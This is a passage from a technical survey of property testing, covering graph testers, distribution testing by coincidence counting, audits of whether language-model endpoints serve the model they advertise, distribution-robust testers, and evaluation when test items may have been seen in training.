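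Goldreich and Ron's tester nearly matches this bound by using random walks, which move to a random neighbour at each step:

1. Pick a random starting vertex.
2. Run about √n random walks from it, each with a length polynomial in log n and 1/ε.
3. Reject if two walks reach the same vertex, one after an even number of steps and the other after an odd number.

Two such walks together form a closed route with an odd number of steps, which must contain an odd cycle. A two-colourable graph has no odd cycles, so the tester never rejects such a graph.

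To see why the test rejects far graphs, suppose first that the walks spread evenly over the whole graph. Colour each vertex by whether walks reach it more often after an even or an odd number of steps. If one of the two were much more common at nearly every vertex, very few edges would join vertices of the same colour, because one more step changes even to odd, and the graph would be close to two-colourable. In a far graph, walks must therefore reach many vertices about equally often in both ways. √n walks that end at nearly random vertices form about n/2 pairs, so we can expect some pairs to meet. In a constant share of those meetings, one walk will have taken an even number of steps and the other an odd number.

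In some graphs, walks get stuck in one region and don't spread evenly. Goldreich and Ron handle these by showing that removing a small share of the edges leaves parts in which the walks do spread evenly. *Lecture Notes on Testing Graph Properties in the Bounded-Degree Graph Model* (Goldreich, 2016) gives the total number of queries as Õ(√n) times a polynomial in 1/ε. In 2011, Andris Ambainis and colleagues found a quantum algorithm that needs about n^(1/3) queries, and Kayal and colleagues proved that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors. To test whether a graph can be coloured with three colours instead of two, a non-quantum tester needs a number of queries proportional to n.

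### Planarity and partition oracles

A graph is planar if we can draw it on a flat sheet without any edges crossing. A random graph with three edges per vertex is far from planar, but a short search in it again finds only a tree, which is planar. A tester with a constant number of queries therefore can't expect to find a non-planar part as evidence. Such testers still exist because they can measure how easily the graph breaks into small pieces when edges are removed.

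A square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 vertices is planar. Cutting it into blocks of 20 by 20 vertices removes 98,000 of its 1,998,000 edges, or 4.9%, and blocks twice as wide need about half as many cuts. In every planar graph with bounded degree, we can likewise remove a small share of the edges and leave pieces whose size depends on that share but not on n. Graphs with this property are called hyperfinite. In a typical random graph with three edges per vertex, by contrast, many edges leave every small piece, so cutting the graph into small pieces removes a constant share of the edges.

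A checker cannot compute such a partition for a huge graph, but it can find the piece that contains a given vertex. Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues introduced a procedure for this, called a partition oracle, in 2009. *Reducing the Randomness in Partition Oracles for Bounded Degree Minor-Free Graphs* (Kumar, Lahiri and Seshadhri, 2026) defines it by three conditions. The pieces it returns for different vertices must form one consistent partition into connected pieces. With probability at least 2/3, at most εdn edges run between pieces. The number of queries for each vertex must not depend on n.

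An early version of the oracle simulates a simple procedure that divides the whole graph into pieces. The procedure gives each vertex a random number and goes through the vertices in increasing order. If a vertex doesn't yet belong to a piece, the procedure looks for a small connected set of unassigned vertices that contains the vertex and has few edges leaving the set, and makes that set a piece. If there is none, the vertex becomes a piece by itself.

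To find one vertex's piece, the oracle checks only what happened at nearby vertices with lower numbers. What happened there depends in turn on vertices near them with still lower numbers. Long chains of decreasing random numbers are rare, so the search usually stops early. All calls to the oracle use the same random numbers, so their answers are consistent.

The test for planarity then has two parts:

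1. Sample random edges and use the oracle to see whether their ends lie in the same piece. Reject if the estimated number of edges between pieces is too high for a planar graph.
2. Sample random vertices, find their pieces, and reject if any piece is not planar.

A planar graph passes the first part with high probability and always passes the second, since every piece of a planar graph is planar. Suppose instead that the graph is ε-far from planar but at most εdn/2 edges run between pieces. After removing those edges, we must remove more than εdn/2 others to make the graph planar, all from non-planar pieces. Pieces with W vertices in total contain at most dW/2 edges, so the non-planar pieces contain more than εn vertices. For ε = 1%, checking the pieces of 299 random vertices finds a non-planar one with at least 95% probability.

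This tester has two-sided error. When it rejects in the second part, the checker can show the non-planar piece as evidence. A rejection in the first part is based only on an estimate, so anyone who doubts it has to repeat the test with new random numbers.

The same method works for every minor-closed property, meaning one that a graph keeps when we delete a vertex, delete an edge, or merge the two ends of an edge. The original oracle needed (d/ε)^poly(d/ε) queries per vertex. Reut Levi and Ron reduced this to (d/ε)^log(d/ε), and in 2021 Akash Kumar, C. Seshadhri and Andrew Stolman reduced it to a polynomial in d/ε.

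All these oracles needed at least about n random bits, so writing down the random numbers could take as long as reading the graph. Kumar and colleagues have reduced the number of random bits to order log n for constant d and ε. They also note that a checker could compute each vertex's random number by hashing its label, which they expect to work on most graphs, although no proof covers every graph.

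Partition oracles explain much of what is testable with a constant number of queries in the bounded-degree model. *Testing Depth First Search Numbering* (Czumaj, Sohler and Walzer, 2025) summarises two general results. Every property that only hyperfinite graphs have is testable with a constant number of queries, and any property that is testable this way contains either only finitely many graphs or infinitely many hyperfinite ones. There is still no complete characterisation like the one for dense graphs.

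### Networks with hubs

Many real networks fit neither model because most of their users have few contacts but some have millions. If d has to be as large as the biggest hub's number of contacts, εdn can exceed the number of edges in the network, and every network is again close to the empty graph. A general model avoids this by measuring distance relative to the actual number of edges, m, and it allows both kinds of query. *Tight bounds for testing bipartiteness in general graphs* shows that testing two-colourability then takes Õ(min(√n, n²/m)) queries. For a million vertices, this stays at about 1,000 until the graph has about a billion edges, then falls as edges are added.

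The random-neighbour model also has no degree limit. In each query, the tester picks a vertex and receives one of its neighbours at random. A graph is ε-far from a property if more than εn edges have to change to give it that property. Humeau, Kanté and colleagues (2025) describe a tester for whether a graph contains a connected subgraph H in *Testing H-freeness on sparse graphs, the case of bounded expansion*. The tester starts at a random vertex and asks for a few random neighbours, then does the same from each of those, for as many rounds as H has vertices. It repeats this search and rejects if it finds a copy of H. Humeau and colleagues proved that a constant number of queries is enough for a broad range of sparse graphs, including planar graphs with vertices of any degree.

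Lachish, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A characterization of one-sided error testable graph properties in bounded degeneracy graphs*, studied graphs whose vertices can be ordered so that each has at most p neighbours before it. Such graphs have few edges overall, but some vertices may have very many neighbours. Suppose H is a fixed graph that stays connected when we remove any one vertex. They showed that a constant number of queries can test, with one-sided error, whether a graph contains no copy of H if and only if H also stays connected when we remove any set of vertices with no edges between them. A triangle meets this condition. A four-cycle doesn't, because removing two opposite corners separates the other two.

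Four-cycles can be hard to find when two opposite corners are hubs. Suppose a graph has two groups of √n hubs, and each hub in one group is connected to each hub in the other by two separate paths, each through one ordinary vertex. Each pair of paths forms a four-cycle, giving n four-cycles that share no edges, so the graph is far from being free of four-cycles. But with n = 10^8, each hub has 20,000 neighbours, and after a tester has found one path between two hubs, only one of those neighbours leads to the second path. Lachish and colleagues show that ℓ queries find a four-cycle with probability at most of order ℓ²/√n, so a tester needs at least about n^(1/4) queries.

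The problem disappears if the property also forbids vertices with ten or more neighbours. If large hubs make a graph's four-cycles hard to find, the hubs themselves violate the property, and the tester can detect them.

The table gives the number of queries for a 2/3 chance of a correct answer.

| Property | Model | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Dense | None if ε is at least 1/n |
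| Two-colourability | Dense | Õ(1/ε²) |
| k-colourability | Dense | Õ(k²/ε²) |
| Triangle-freeness | Dense | At least (1/ε)^Ω(log 1/ε); best upper bound is a tower of height O(log 1/ε) |
| Any hereditary property | Dense | Constant for each ε, but sometimes enormous |
| Connectivity | Degree at most d | Õ(1/ε) |
| Two-colourability | Degree at most d | About √n for constant ε |
| Planarity and other minor-closed properties | Degree at most d | Polynomial in d/ε |
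| Two-colourability | General, with m edges | Õ(min(√n, n²/m)) for constant ε |
| Triangle-freeness | Random neighbour, few edges overall | Constant for each ε |
| No four-cycles | Random neighbour, few edges overall | At least about n^(1/4) with one-sided error |

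## Checking a dataset or a generative model from samples

When a checker tests a generative model or a stream of customer records, the object it tests is a probability distribution. The model can return different outputs for the same prompt, and each draw from the stream brings a new record, whereas a function returns the same value whenever the checker queries the same place. The checker usually has only samples from the distribution and can't look up the probability of a particular value.

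The distance between two distributions P and Q is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals half the total difference over single values:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all values x.

Suppose a program should pick one of N = 1,000,000 test cases uniformly at random, but only uses half of them. The event "a case from the other half" has probability 1/2 under the uniform distribution and 0 under the program, so the program is at distance 1/2 from uniform. A checker who knew which half was missing would notice within a few draws, but a tester doesn't know which half it is.

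### Counting coincidences

A single draw from the faulty program gives such a tester no information. But two draws from it are twice as likely to match as two draws from a correct program, because the faulty program produces only half as many values.

The same idea works for every source that is far from uniform. Two independent draws from P coincide with probability Σ P(x)². If we write P(x) = 1/N + a(x), the deviations a(x) add up to 0, so Σ P(x)² = 1/N + Σ a(x)². If P is ε-far from uniform, the sizes of the N deviations add up to more than 2ε. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the deviations have the same size, so it is at least N(2ε/N)² = 4ε²/N. So two draws coincide with probability 1/N if the source is uniform and at least (1 + 4ε²)/N if it is ε-far.

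A sample of m draws contains about m²/2 pairs, so a uniform source produces about m²/(2N) coincidences on average. This count typically varies by its square root, m/√(2N). An ε-far source produces at least 4ε² · m²/(2N) more coincidences, and this excess is clearly larger than the variation once m is some constant times √N/ε². Goldreich and Ron proposed the test and proved that order √N/ε⁴ draws are enough. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) improved this to order √N/ε², which matches a lower bound by Paninski.

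For the million test cases, 2,000 draws give on average about two coincidences if the program is correct and four if it uses only half the cases. A checker who rejects at three or more would reject a correct program 32% of the time and accept the faulty one 24% of the time. With 10,000 draws the averages are 50 and 100, and a limit of 72 keeps both errors below 1%. A program at distance 10% is much harder to detect, because it may produce only 4% more coincidences than a correct one. Keeping both errors to 5% then takes about 120,000 draws.

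The constant in the theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues would require 3.2 million draws to detect the program that uses half the cases, so a designer is better off simulating the test. If the error is still too high, a larger sample lowers it. *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) shows that a single run can give high confidence, while earlier guarantees needed several parallel runs.

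No other test can work with far fewer than √N draws. A sample that small usually contains no repeats, so the checker sees only a list of different values. If the missing half was chosen at random, every such list is equally likely whether the program is correct or faulty.

The calculation assumes independent draws. A program that goes through its 500,000 cases in a shuffled order produces no coincidences in the first 10,000 draws, so it would pass. A correct program produces 50 on average and would almost never produce none, so a checker should also reject a count that is far too low.

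### Comparing with a known distribution, or with another source

Most sources aren't meant to be uniform. If the checker knows what the probabilities should be, it can turn the problem into a uniformity test. Suppose values A, B and C should have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The checker splits A into two copies and flips a coin to choose between them whenever the source returns A. A correct source is now uniform over four values. A faulty source is as far from uniform as it was from the correct probabilities, because splitting a value divides its deviation between the copies without changing the total. Goldreich showed that this works for any known distribution and increases the number of draws by at most a constant factor. Black and Ye (2025) note in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* that the comparison therefore also takes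 Θ(√N/ε²) draws.

To compare two unknown sources P and Q, the checker counts coincidences within each sample and between the two samples. This works because

Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² = Σ P(x)² + Σ Q(x)² − 2 Σ P(x)Q(x).

If the sources are the same, a draw from P coincides with a draw from Q as often as with another draw from P.

Common values now produce many coincidences, and the random variation in that number can hide a difference among the rare values. To reduce this variation, the checker can use k draws to find the common values and split them, giving each value one extra copy for every time it appears. Two later draws then coincide with probability at most about 1/k, and for constant ε the comparison needs about N/√k further draws. The total number of draws is smallest when k is about N^(2/3). The full bound is Θ(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) + √N/ε²).

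Both comparisons assume that a good source matches exactly. A tolerant tester needs nearly N draws.

### Why this fails for text

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 50,000 possible tokens at each of 100 positions, there are about 10^470 possible texts. The table shows how the number of draws grows for constant ε, ignoring constant factors.

| Possible outputs | N | Known distribution, √N | Two unknown sources, N^(2/3) |
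|---|---|---|---|
| A million test cases | 10^6 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 positions, two options at each | about 10^30 | about 10^15 | about 10^20 |
| 100 positions, 50,000 tokens at each | about 10^470 | about 10^235 | about 10^313 |

Real text uses only a tiny share of the possible sequences, but even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, a checker would still need about 10^15 draws (middle row).

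Suppose a service stores a trillion of a model's answers to some prompt and returns one of them at random each time. If the model itself practically never repeats an answer, the total variation distance between the service and the model is almost 1. Yet 100,000 draws from the service have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing a repeat. Most users wouldn't mind such a service, so total variation distance is a stricter standard than they need.

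### Settling for less, or asking for more access

A checker can instead decide in advance which differences matter. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) fix a class of yes-or-no questions about an output. They define the fooling distance between two distributions as the largest difference, for any question in the class, in how often the answer is yes. If the class contained every possible question, this would be the total variation distance.

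One example is a set of patient records with many yes-or-no features, where the goal is to check whether a simple rule picks out an over-represented group. With 100 features, there are about 1.3 million rules that each fix the values of three features. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,600 patients are enough to estimate the share that fits each rule to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate. Testing whether the records are uniformly distributed over all combinations of feature values would take about 10^15 patients.

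In general, O(d/ε²) samples are enough, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of outputs that its questions can divide into yes and no in every possible way. Checking every question can still take far too much computing time. The checker also cannot detect a difference that no question in the class captures, such as the one between the model and the trillion stored answers. Assuming that the source has a simple form, such as a Bayesian network, also reduces the number of samples needed, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

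Conditional sampling keeps the strict standard but needs more access to the source. The checker names a set of values and receives draws restricted to that set. For the million test cases, it can take one ordinary draw x, pick a case y uniformly at random, and ask for ten draws restricted to x and y. A correct program returns x all ten times with probability 1 in 1,024. The program that uses half the cases always returns x if y is in the missing half. Five rounds catch that program with 97% probability and use 55 draws in total, whatever the value of N. Detecting smaller distances takes more draws, but the number depends only on ε.

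Sourav Chakraborty and Kuldeep Meel used this idea in Barbarik, a test for programs that should return a uniformly random solution of a logical formula. The checker obtains restricted draws by rewriting the formula so that the only solutions left correspond to x and y. This assumes that the sampler returns those solutions in the same proportion as it returns x and y on the original formula. A sampler that is closer to uniform on rewritten formulas than on the originals could pass when it should fail. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) reports that Barbarik rejected several samplers, which supports the assumption for those samplers but not for the ones it accepted.

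Barbarik also needs a trusted sampler to supply y. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) warns that the results are unreliable if that sampler isn't uniform. *On Testing of Samplers* extends the method to non-uniform targets with Barbarik2, but Barbarik2 needs too many queries for large problems. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) reduces the number of queries exponentially. A checker can restrict a language model to answers that start a certain way by fixing the first words, but few services would let a checker restrict the model to two complete texts.

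Access to the code can help even more if it lets the checker compute the probability that each of two models, P and Q, gives to any output. TV(P, Q) is then the average of 1 − Q(x)/P(x) over draws x from P, with negative values counted as 0. Each value averaged is between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, 738 draws are enough to estimate the distance to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however many outputs are possible.

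With a language model's weights, a checker can feasibly compute the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For other programs, finding the probability of one output can require counting all the random seeds that lead to it. An untrusted helper could supply the probabilities if the checker had a way to catch false ones. The checker also needs to know that the code it was given is the code that actually runs, since a provider can publish one model and serve another.

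If the provider reveals the random seed behind each answer, an auditor who has the model's weights can recompute the answer and compare the two. The auditor can then check answers one by one instead of testing their distribution. If every substituted answer produced a mismatch, the usual 299 answers would be enough to detect substitution in 1% of answers. But honest answers can also differ slightly from the recomputed ones, because the same calculation may round differently on different machines. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this use of a shared seed with tests that only compare distributions.

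In other cases, drawing records is easy, but finding out which are relevant is hard. Black and Ye consider a pool in which only a share λ of the records belongs to the population of interest, and an expert can verify any record. Verifying every draw takes on the order of √N/(ε²λ) draws and as many verifications. If the checker instead takes about N draws and chooses which to verify, it needs on the order of 1/(ε⁴λ²) verifications. With N = 1,000,000, ε = 1/2 and λ = 10%, and ignoring constants, the second method reduces the number of records the expert must verify from 40,000 to 1,600 but raises the number of draws from 40,000 to a million. Taking N draws is infeasible for text.

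### Does an endpoint serve the model it claims?

Companies sell access to language models through endpoints, internet addresses that take a prompt and return text. The customer can't see which model produced it. A provider can save money by quantising the model (storing its weights at lower precision) or by switching to a cheaper one.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare two unknown sources by sampling answers from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. A small sample may contain no two identical answers, so they count partial coincidences, meaning the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. If answers agree more within each sample than between the samples, this suggests that the endpoint differs from the copy. To see how large a difference chance could produce, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times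 and recompute the difference each time.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, each answer at most 50 tokens long, the test had a median probability of 77.4% of detecting quantised or watermarked models, with a 5% false alarm rate. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

The statistic compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model answers "yes sir" or "no madam", each half the time, and a substitute answers "yes madam" or "no sir", each half the time. The two never give the same answer, but each word appears equally often at its position in both, so the statistic would show no difference even with unlimited samples.

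In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, all claiming to serve Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful and flagged 11 endpoints. If all 31 had been faithful, their rule would have flagged fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the result. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models. Its version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

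The test can't show what caused a difference, and a pass doesn't rule out small changes. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, as the paper discloses.)

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured the test's errors on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of them with a substituted model. The test wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest samples and missed 18.7% of substituted ones. LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few selected prompts, had lower error rates, 3% and 5%. Zhang and colleagues then examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers. For 11 of them, LLMmap matched the answers to a different model from the one advertised.

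The result of an audit can depend on the prompts. LLMmap correctly identified one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model passed the test by Gao and colleagues on mathematics and science questions. But it failed the test on two sets of harmful requests, and it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. An auditor who cares about medical answers should therefore test with medical questions.

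### Newer tests, and honest endpoints that differ

Later tests replace the huge set of possible texts with a small set of outcomes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy of the claimed model. It scores each answer by how probable its tokens are under that model, then finds the rank of the endpoint's answer. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, every rank is equally likely, so the auditor only has to test whether the ranks are uniform over 101 values. The prompts can be ordinary user requests, which matters because a dishonest provider who recognised unusual audit prompts could send only those to the real model.

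Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, instead ask the endpoint to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the auditor can compare the frequencies with those of a trusted endpoint and needs no access to the weights. Recording the reference frequencies takes 5,000 requests. An audit then uses five prompts with 50 answers each and costs at most about five cents. For the four models in the cost analysis, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, averaged over the genuine model and 15 substitutes. But a provider can easily recognise five fixed prompts, and the audit tests only how the model picks from lists.

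These frequencies also change with the provider's settings, even when the model stays the same. With settings such as a requirement to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the test rejected the genuine DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits. Honest providers choose different settings, often without documenting them. The auditor therefore has to decide which settings count as faithful and accept all of them, which makes it harder to detect a provider that takes a small share of its answers from another model. If a provider replaces 10% of the answers, the total variation distance is a tenth of what it would be if the provider replaced them all, and the squared differences that Gao and colleagues estimate are a hundredth as large.

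Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that don't fit:

1. Score how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, in standard deviations from what that model would typically produce.
2. Choose the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, that brings the average score closest to zero. This absorbs shifts that affect all the answers together.
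3. Count the answers that still score above 3. Flag the endpoint if there are more than honest answers would produce in 95% of audits, under the worst of 16 to 19 accepted settings.

With 200 requests, the limit was between five and eight such answers, while a provider that replaces 10% of answers replaces about 20. Across 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The test detected 10% substitution with probability at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The tests by Gao and colleagues and the rank test, as adapted by Mei and colleagues, never detected it in the main short-answer settings. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Mei and colleagues also developed the test that performed best.

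The choice of accepted settings affected the verdicts. If the accepted settings had not included those that penalise repetition, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. It flagged another provider, which openly adds its own instructions to each prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The test can also miss a substitute that is similar to the expected model. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's platform with its default settings, the test detected it at most 7% of the time in long answers, even when a quarter of 400 requests went to the substitute.

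## When the inputs or the object change between the check and the use

The testers described so far measure distance on inputs that the checker draws, usually uniformly at random. In use, the inputs may follow a different distribution. A developer may also have trained a model on the test items, and the holder of a dataset may delete records once an inspector starts asking for them. In these cases, the earlier guarantees no longer hold as stated, but often some can be recovered.

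### Inputs from another distribution

Suppose the inputs in use come from a distribution D. The distance that matters is then

dist_D(f, P) = the minimum, over all g in P, of the probability that f(x) ≠ g(x) when x comes from D.

A test on uniform inputs gives little information about this distance. The earlier 40-bit program computes a parity correctly except when the first 20 bits are all ones. If half of the users' inputs start with 20 ones and all other bits are random, the program's distance from linear, measured on these inputs, is about 1/4.

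A distribution-free tester must be correct for every D, although it can only draw samples from D. For linearity this costs little, because self-correction works at every input:

1. Run 11 rounds of the three-query linearity test on uniform inputs.
2. Draw x from D and a uniformly random r, and reject if f(x) differs from f(x + r) + f(r). Repeat this with fresh draws.

The first step rejects any function at uniform distance 0.1 or more from linear with 95% probability. If f is within distance 0.1 of some linear function g, then for every x, f(x + r) + f(r) equals g(x) with probability at least 80% over the random choice of r. If f is also ε-far from linear under D, then f(x) differs from g(x) with probability greater than ε, so each comparison of f(x) with f(x + r) + f(r) fails with probability at least 0.8ε. For ε = 1%, 373 comparisons are enough, and the whole test takes 1,152 queries.

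Juntas also have distribution-free testers, which need a number of queries polynomial in k/ε if they can choose the queries adaptively. An auditor can therefore use real applicants to test whether a lender's classifier depends on only a few facts. Monotonicity is much harder to test, since Halevy and Kushilevitz proved that distribution-free testers need 2^Θ(n) queries, compared with about √n on uniform inputs. Checking first that the inputs are uniform doesn't help, because that takes about 2^(n/2) samples.

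### Testers that may abstain

Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, propose a compromise. Their distribution-robust testers are designed for a named class of distributions, such as the uniform one alone, but may receive inputs from any D. With probability at least 3/4, such a tester must meet three conditions:

- If f has the property, the tester accepts or abstains.
- If f is ε-far from the property under D, the tester rejects or abstains.
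- If D belongs to the named class, the tester doesn't abstain.

The idea comes from machine learning. Agnostic learners aim to do nearly as well as the best function in a class even when some labels are wrong, but they are often fast only if the data follow a convenient distribution. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) therefore pairs each learner with a tester, an approach called testable learning. The tester must usually accept data that satisfy the assumption, and cases where the tester accepts but the learner fails must be rare.

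For weighted votes on Gaussian data, the tester only compares the data's low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, with those of a Gaussian. Passing is enough for the learner to work, though it doesn't prove that the data are Gaussian. Bun and colleagues point out that no finite sample could prove that in total variation distance. The running time is polynomial in n for any fixed ε. The same approach fails for monotone functions, where a learner that can rely on uniform inputs takes about 2^√n steps for constant ε, but any tester-learner pair takes 2^Ω(n).

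Chen and colleagues build most of their testers from a simpler "picky" tester. It must accept if f has the property and D is the expected distribution, and it must reject if f is ε-far from the property under D. It is allowed to reject a function that has the property if D is not the expected distribution.

To separate these two causes of rejection, the robust tester runs the picky tester many times on real inputs and equally often on inputs it draws from the expected distribution. If the share of runs that accept differs clearly between the two sets, the robust tester abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that most runs gave. If the function has the property, most runs on the expected distribution accept, so when most runs on real inputs reject, the shares differ and the robust tester abstains.

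The tester has to compare the shares of runs that pass because single verdicts can disagree by chance. A function that is only close to the property may pass half the time even on the expected distribution, where the tester must not abstain. The number of runs needed depends strongly on the margin between the shares. Chen and colleagues set the margin at 0.01, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 88,000 runs on each side for 95% confidence. A margin of 1/6 also satisfies all three conditions and needs only 316 runs on each side.

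A picky tester can be built from a learning algorithm. The checker runs a learner that always outputs some function h with the property, then compares f with h on real inputs drawn from D. If they nearly always agree, f is close to the property under D, even if the learner's assumptions were false.

This works well for conjunctions, which approve an applicant only if every condition on a fixed list holds. On uniform inputs, 11 conditions all hold for only 1 applicant in 2,048. At ε = 1%, a longer list is practically the same as refusing everyone, so the learner can ignore it. A distribution-free tester must also handle long lists that real applicants often satisfy.

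Table entries without ε are for constant ε. A decision list checks conditions in order and returns the answer attached to the first one that holds. A union of k intervals is a function of one number that outputs 1 on at most k intervals.

| Property | One known distribution | Distribution-robust | Distribution-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | O(1/ε) | O(1/ε) | O(1/ε) |
| Conjunctions | Õ(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε) | About n^(1/3) |
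| Decision lists | Õ(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε) | At least about √n |
| Unions of k intervals | O(1/ε⁴) | O(1/ε⁴) | At least about √k |
| Weighted votes | Polynomial in 1/ε | At most about n^(2/3) | About n |
| Monotonicity, non-adaptive | About √n | From 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) to 2^Õ(√n) | 2^Θ(n) |

The lower bound for monotonicity uses functions divided into many regions, like the Talagrand functions described earlier. The violations are in a few regions that uniform inputs almost never reach but inputs from D often do. A non-adaptive checker rarely queries two inputs that are in the same region but far enough apart to show a violation. It therefore can't detect that the function is bad, or even that it should abstain. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an adaptive robust tester could work with polynomially many queries.

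The upper bound doesn't help a lender's auditor either. With 50 features and ε = 5%, the general formula n^(√n/ε) gives about 50^141 queries even without its constant, far more than the 2^50 possible applicants. But the earlier check of a single feature still works if the auditor starts from 299 real applicants instead of random ones. It then puts an upper limit on the share of real applicants with a violation at that feature.

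Even an efficient robust tester may abstain too often to be useful, because it is guaranteed not to do so only on the named distributions. Chen and colleagues also give a tester for conjunctions that uses only random samples. At ε = 1%, it accepts if a list of at most 11 conditions fits the sample well. Otherwise, it abstains if some set of 11 conditions holds together in more than about 0.1% of the sample. Facts about real people are correlated, so there will usually be such a set. On real applicants, this tester can therefore confirm a short list but will hardly ever reject.

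### Test items that the developer has seen

A test set gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy if its items are new to the model. Developers who train on much of the internet can rarely guarantee this. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what an evaluator can still conclude when the developer may have had access to the test items and their answers.

In many cases, the evaluator can conclude nothing about a model's accuracy in use. Suppose two models answer every test item correctly, but on all other inputs one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator sees identical answers, yet the models' accuracies in use differ by the probability that an input is not a test item. Any estimate based on those answers must therefore be wrong by at least half that probability for one of the models. If inputs in use almost never repeat a test item, a perfect score is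 compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

An old test set is therefore enough only if a fairly small number of inputs account for most of the use. Talwar calls such distributions of use amenable and proves that an old test set is always enough for them. Any distribution over finitely many inputs is amenable if we allow enough inputs, so the practical question is how many inputs cover, say, 95% of the use.

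In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, for example, 10,000 different words make up nearly 93% of all occurrences. Suppose an evaluator checks a text-to-speech system on these 10,000 words and finds that the ones it mispronounces account for 2% of all occurrences. The system's error rate on the whole collection is then between 2% and about 9%. These bounds hold even if the developer trained the system on exactly these 10,000 words.

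Memorised answers do no harm here because they are the answers users need. In Talwar's example, many people will ask a transit agency's chatbot for the price of a monthly pass. Removing that question because it appears in the training data would make the test less accurate.

An evaluator who has to estimate the frequencies from the test sample itself needs a larger sample. With k common inputs and a margin of α, Talwar's method needs on the order of k/α² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/α² if the samples are fresh. The extra factor of k is necessary in the worst case, because a developer who has the sample can place a model's errors on inputs that are more common in use than in the sample.

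The evaluator can also measure how much the inputs repeat. Talwar's basic method divides the sample into two parts and counts as a failure every item in the second part that doesn't occur in the first. For a benchmark of 500 different problems, this gives an upper limit of 100% on the error rate, because none of them repeat. Grouping similar items into tasks would create repeats, and Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 tasks. But a model that handles one prompt in a task may fail on the next, so the guarantee doesn't carry over from prompts to tasks.

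These results assume the worst possible developer. In practice, old test sets can still be useful for comparing models. Benjamin Recht and colleagues found that image classifiers scored noticeably lower on newly collected images than on the established benchmark, but the ranking of the classifiers stayed largely the same.

### Using new questions without known answers

An evaluator who can send new inputs to the model can sometimes do better, even without knowing the correct answers to them. Suppose the correct answers are a parity of 40 bits, and the evaluator has 45 random old items with known answers. A model that has memorised those answers and computes a wrong parity everywhere else would be close to linear and answer all 45 correctly, so checking those two properties isn't enough.

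Self-correction solves this problem. For each old item x, the evaluator compares the known answer with the majority value of f(x + r) + f(r) over several random r. The queried inputs are almost never memorised items, so the comparison tests the parity the model computes on other inputs. There are about 2^40 wrong parities, and each fits all 45 old items with probability 1/2^45, so the chance that any of them fits is about 3%. If the self-corrected function matches all the known answers, the evaluator can estimate the model's error rate by comparing its raw answers with the self-corrected ones on fresh inputs.

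Talwar extends this method to other classes of functions with self-correctors, including juntas. The method needs enough old labelled items to identify the right function in the class, roughly one per input bit for parities. An evaluator with that many correct labels could work out the parity and use it instead of the model. But if some of the labels are wrong, evaluating the model is still easy even though learning the parity is believed to be computationally hard.

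Most practical tasks have no known self-corrector, which is a more serious limit. Talwar compares self-correction with shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, which can expose a model that has memorised the position of the right answer. But no theorem guarantees that a model's answers to the shuffled versions can be combined into the right answer.

### Data that disappear during the check

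A company under investigation may hand over the record an inspector requests and then destroy related ones. *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma, 2021) models this with an adversary who answers each query truthfully and then erases up to t entries of the object. The adversary knows the object, the checker's method and all queries so far, but not the checker's future random choices.

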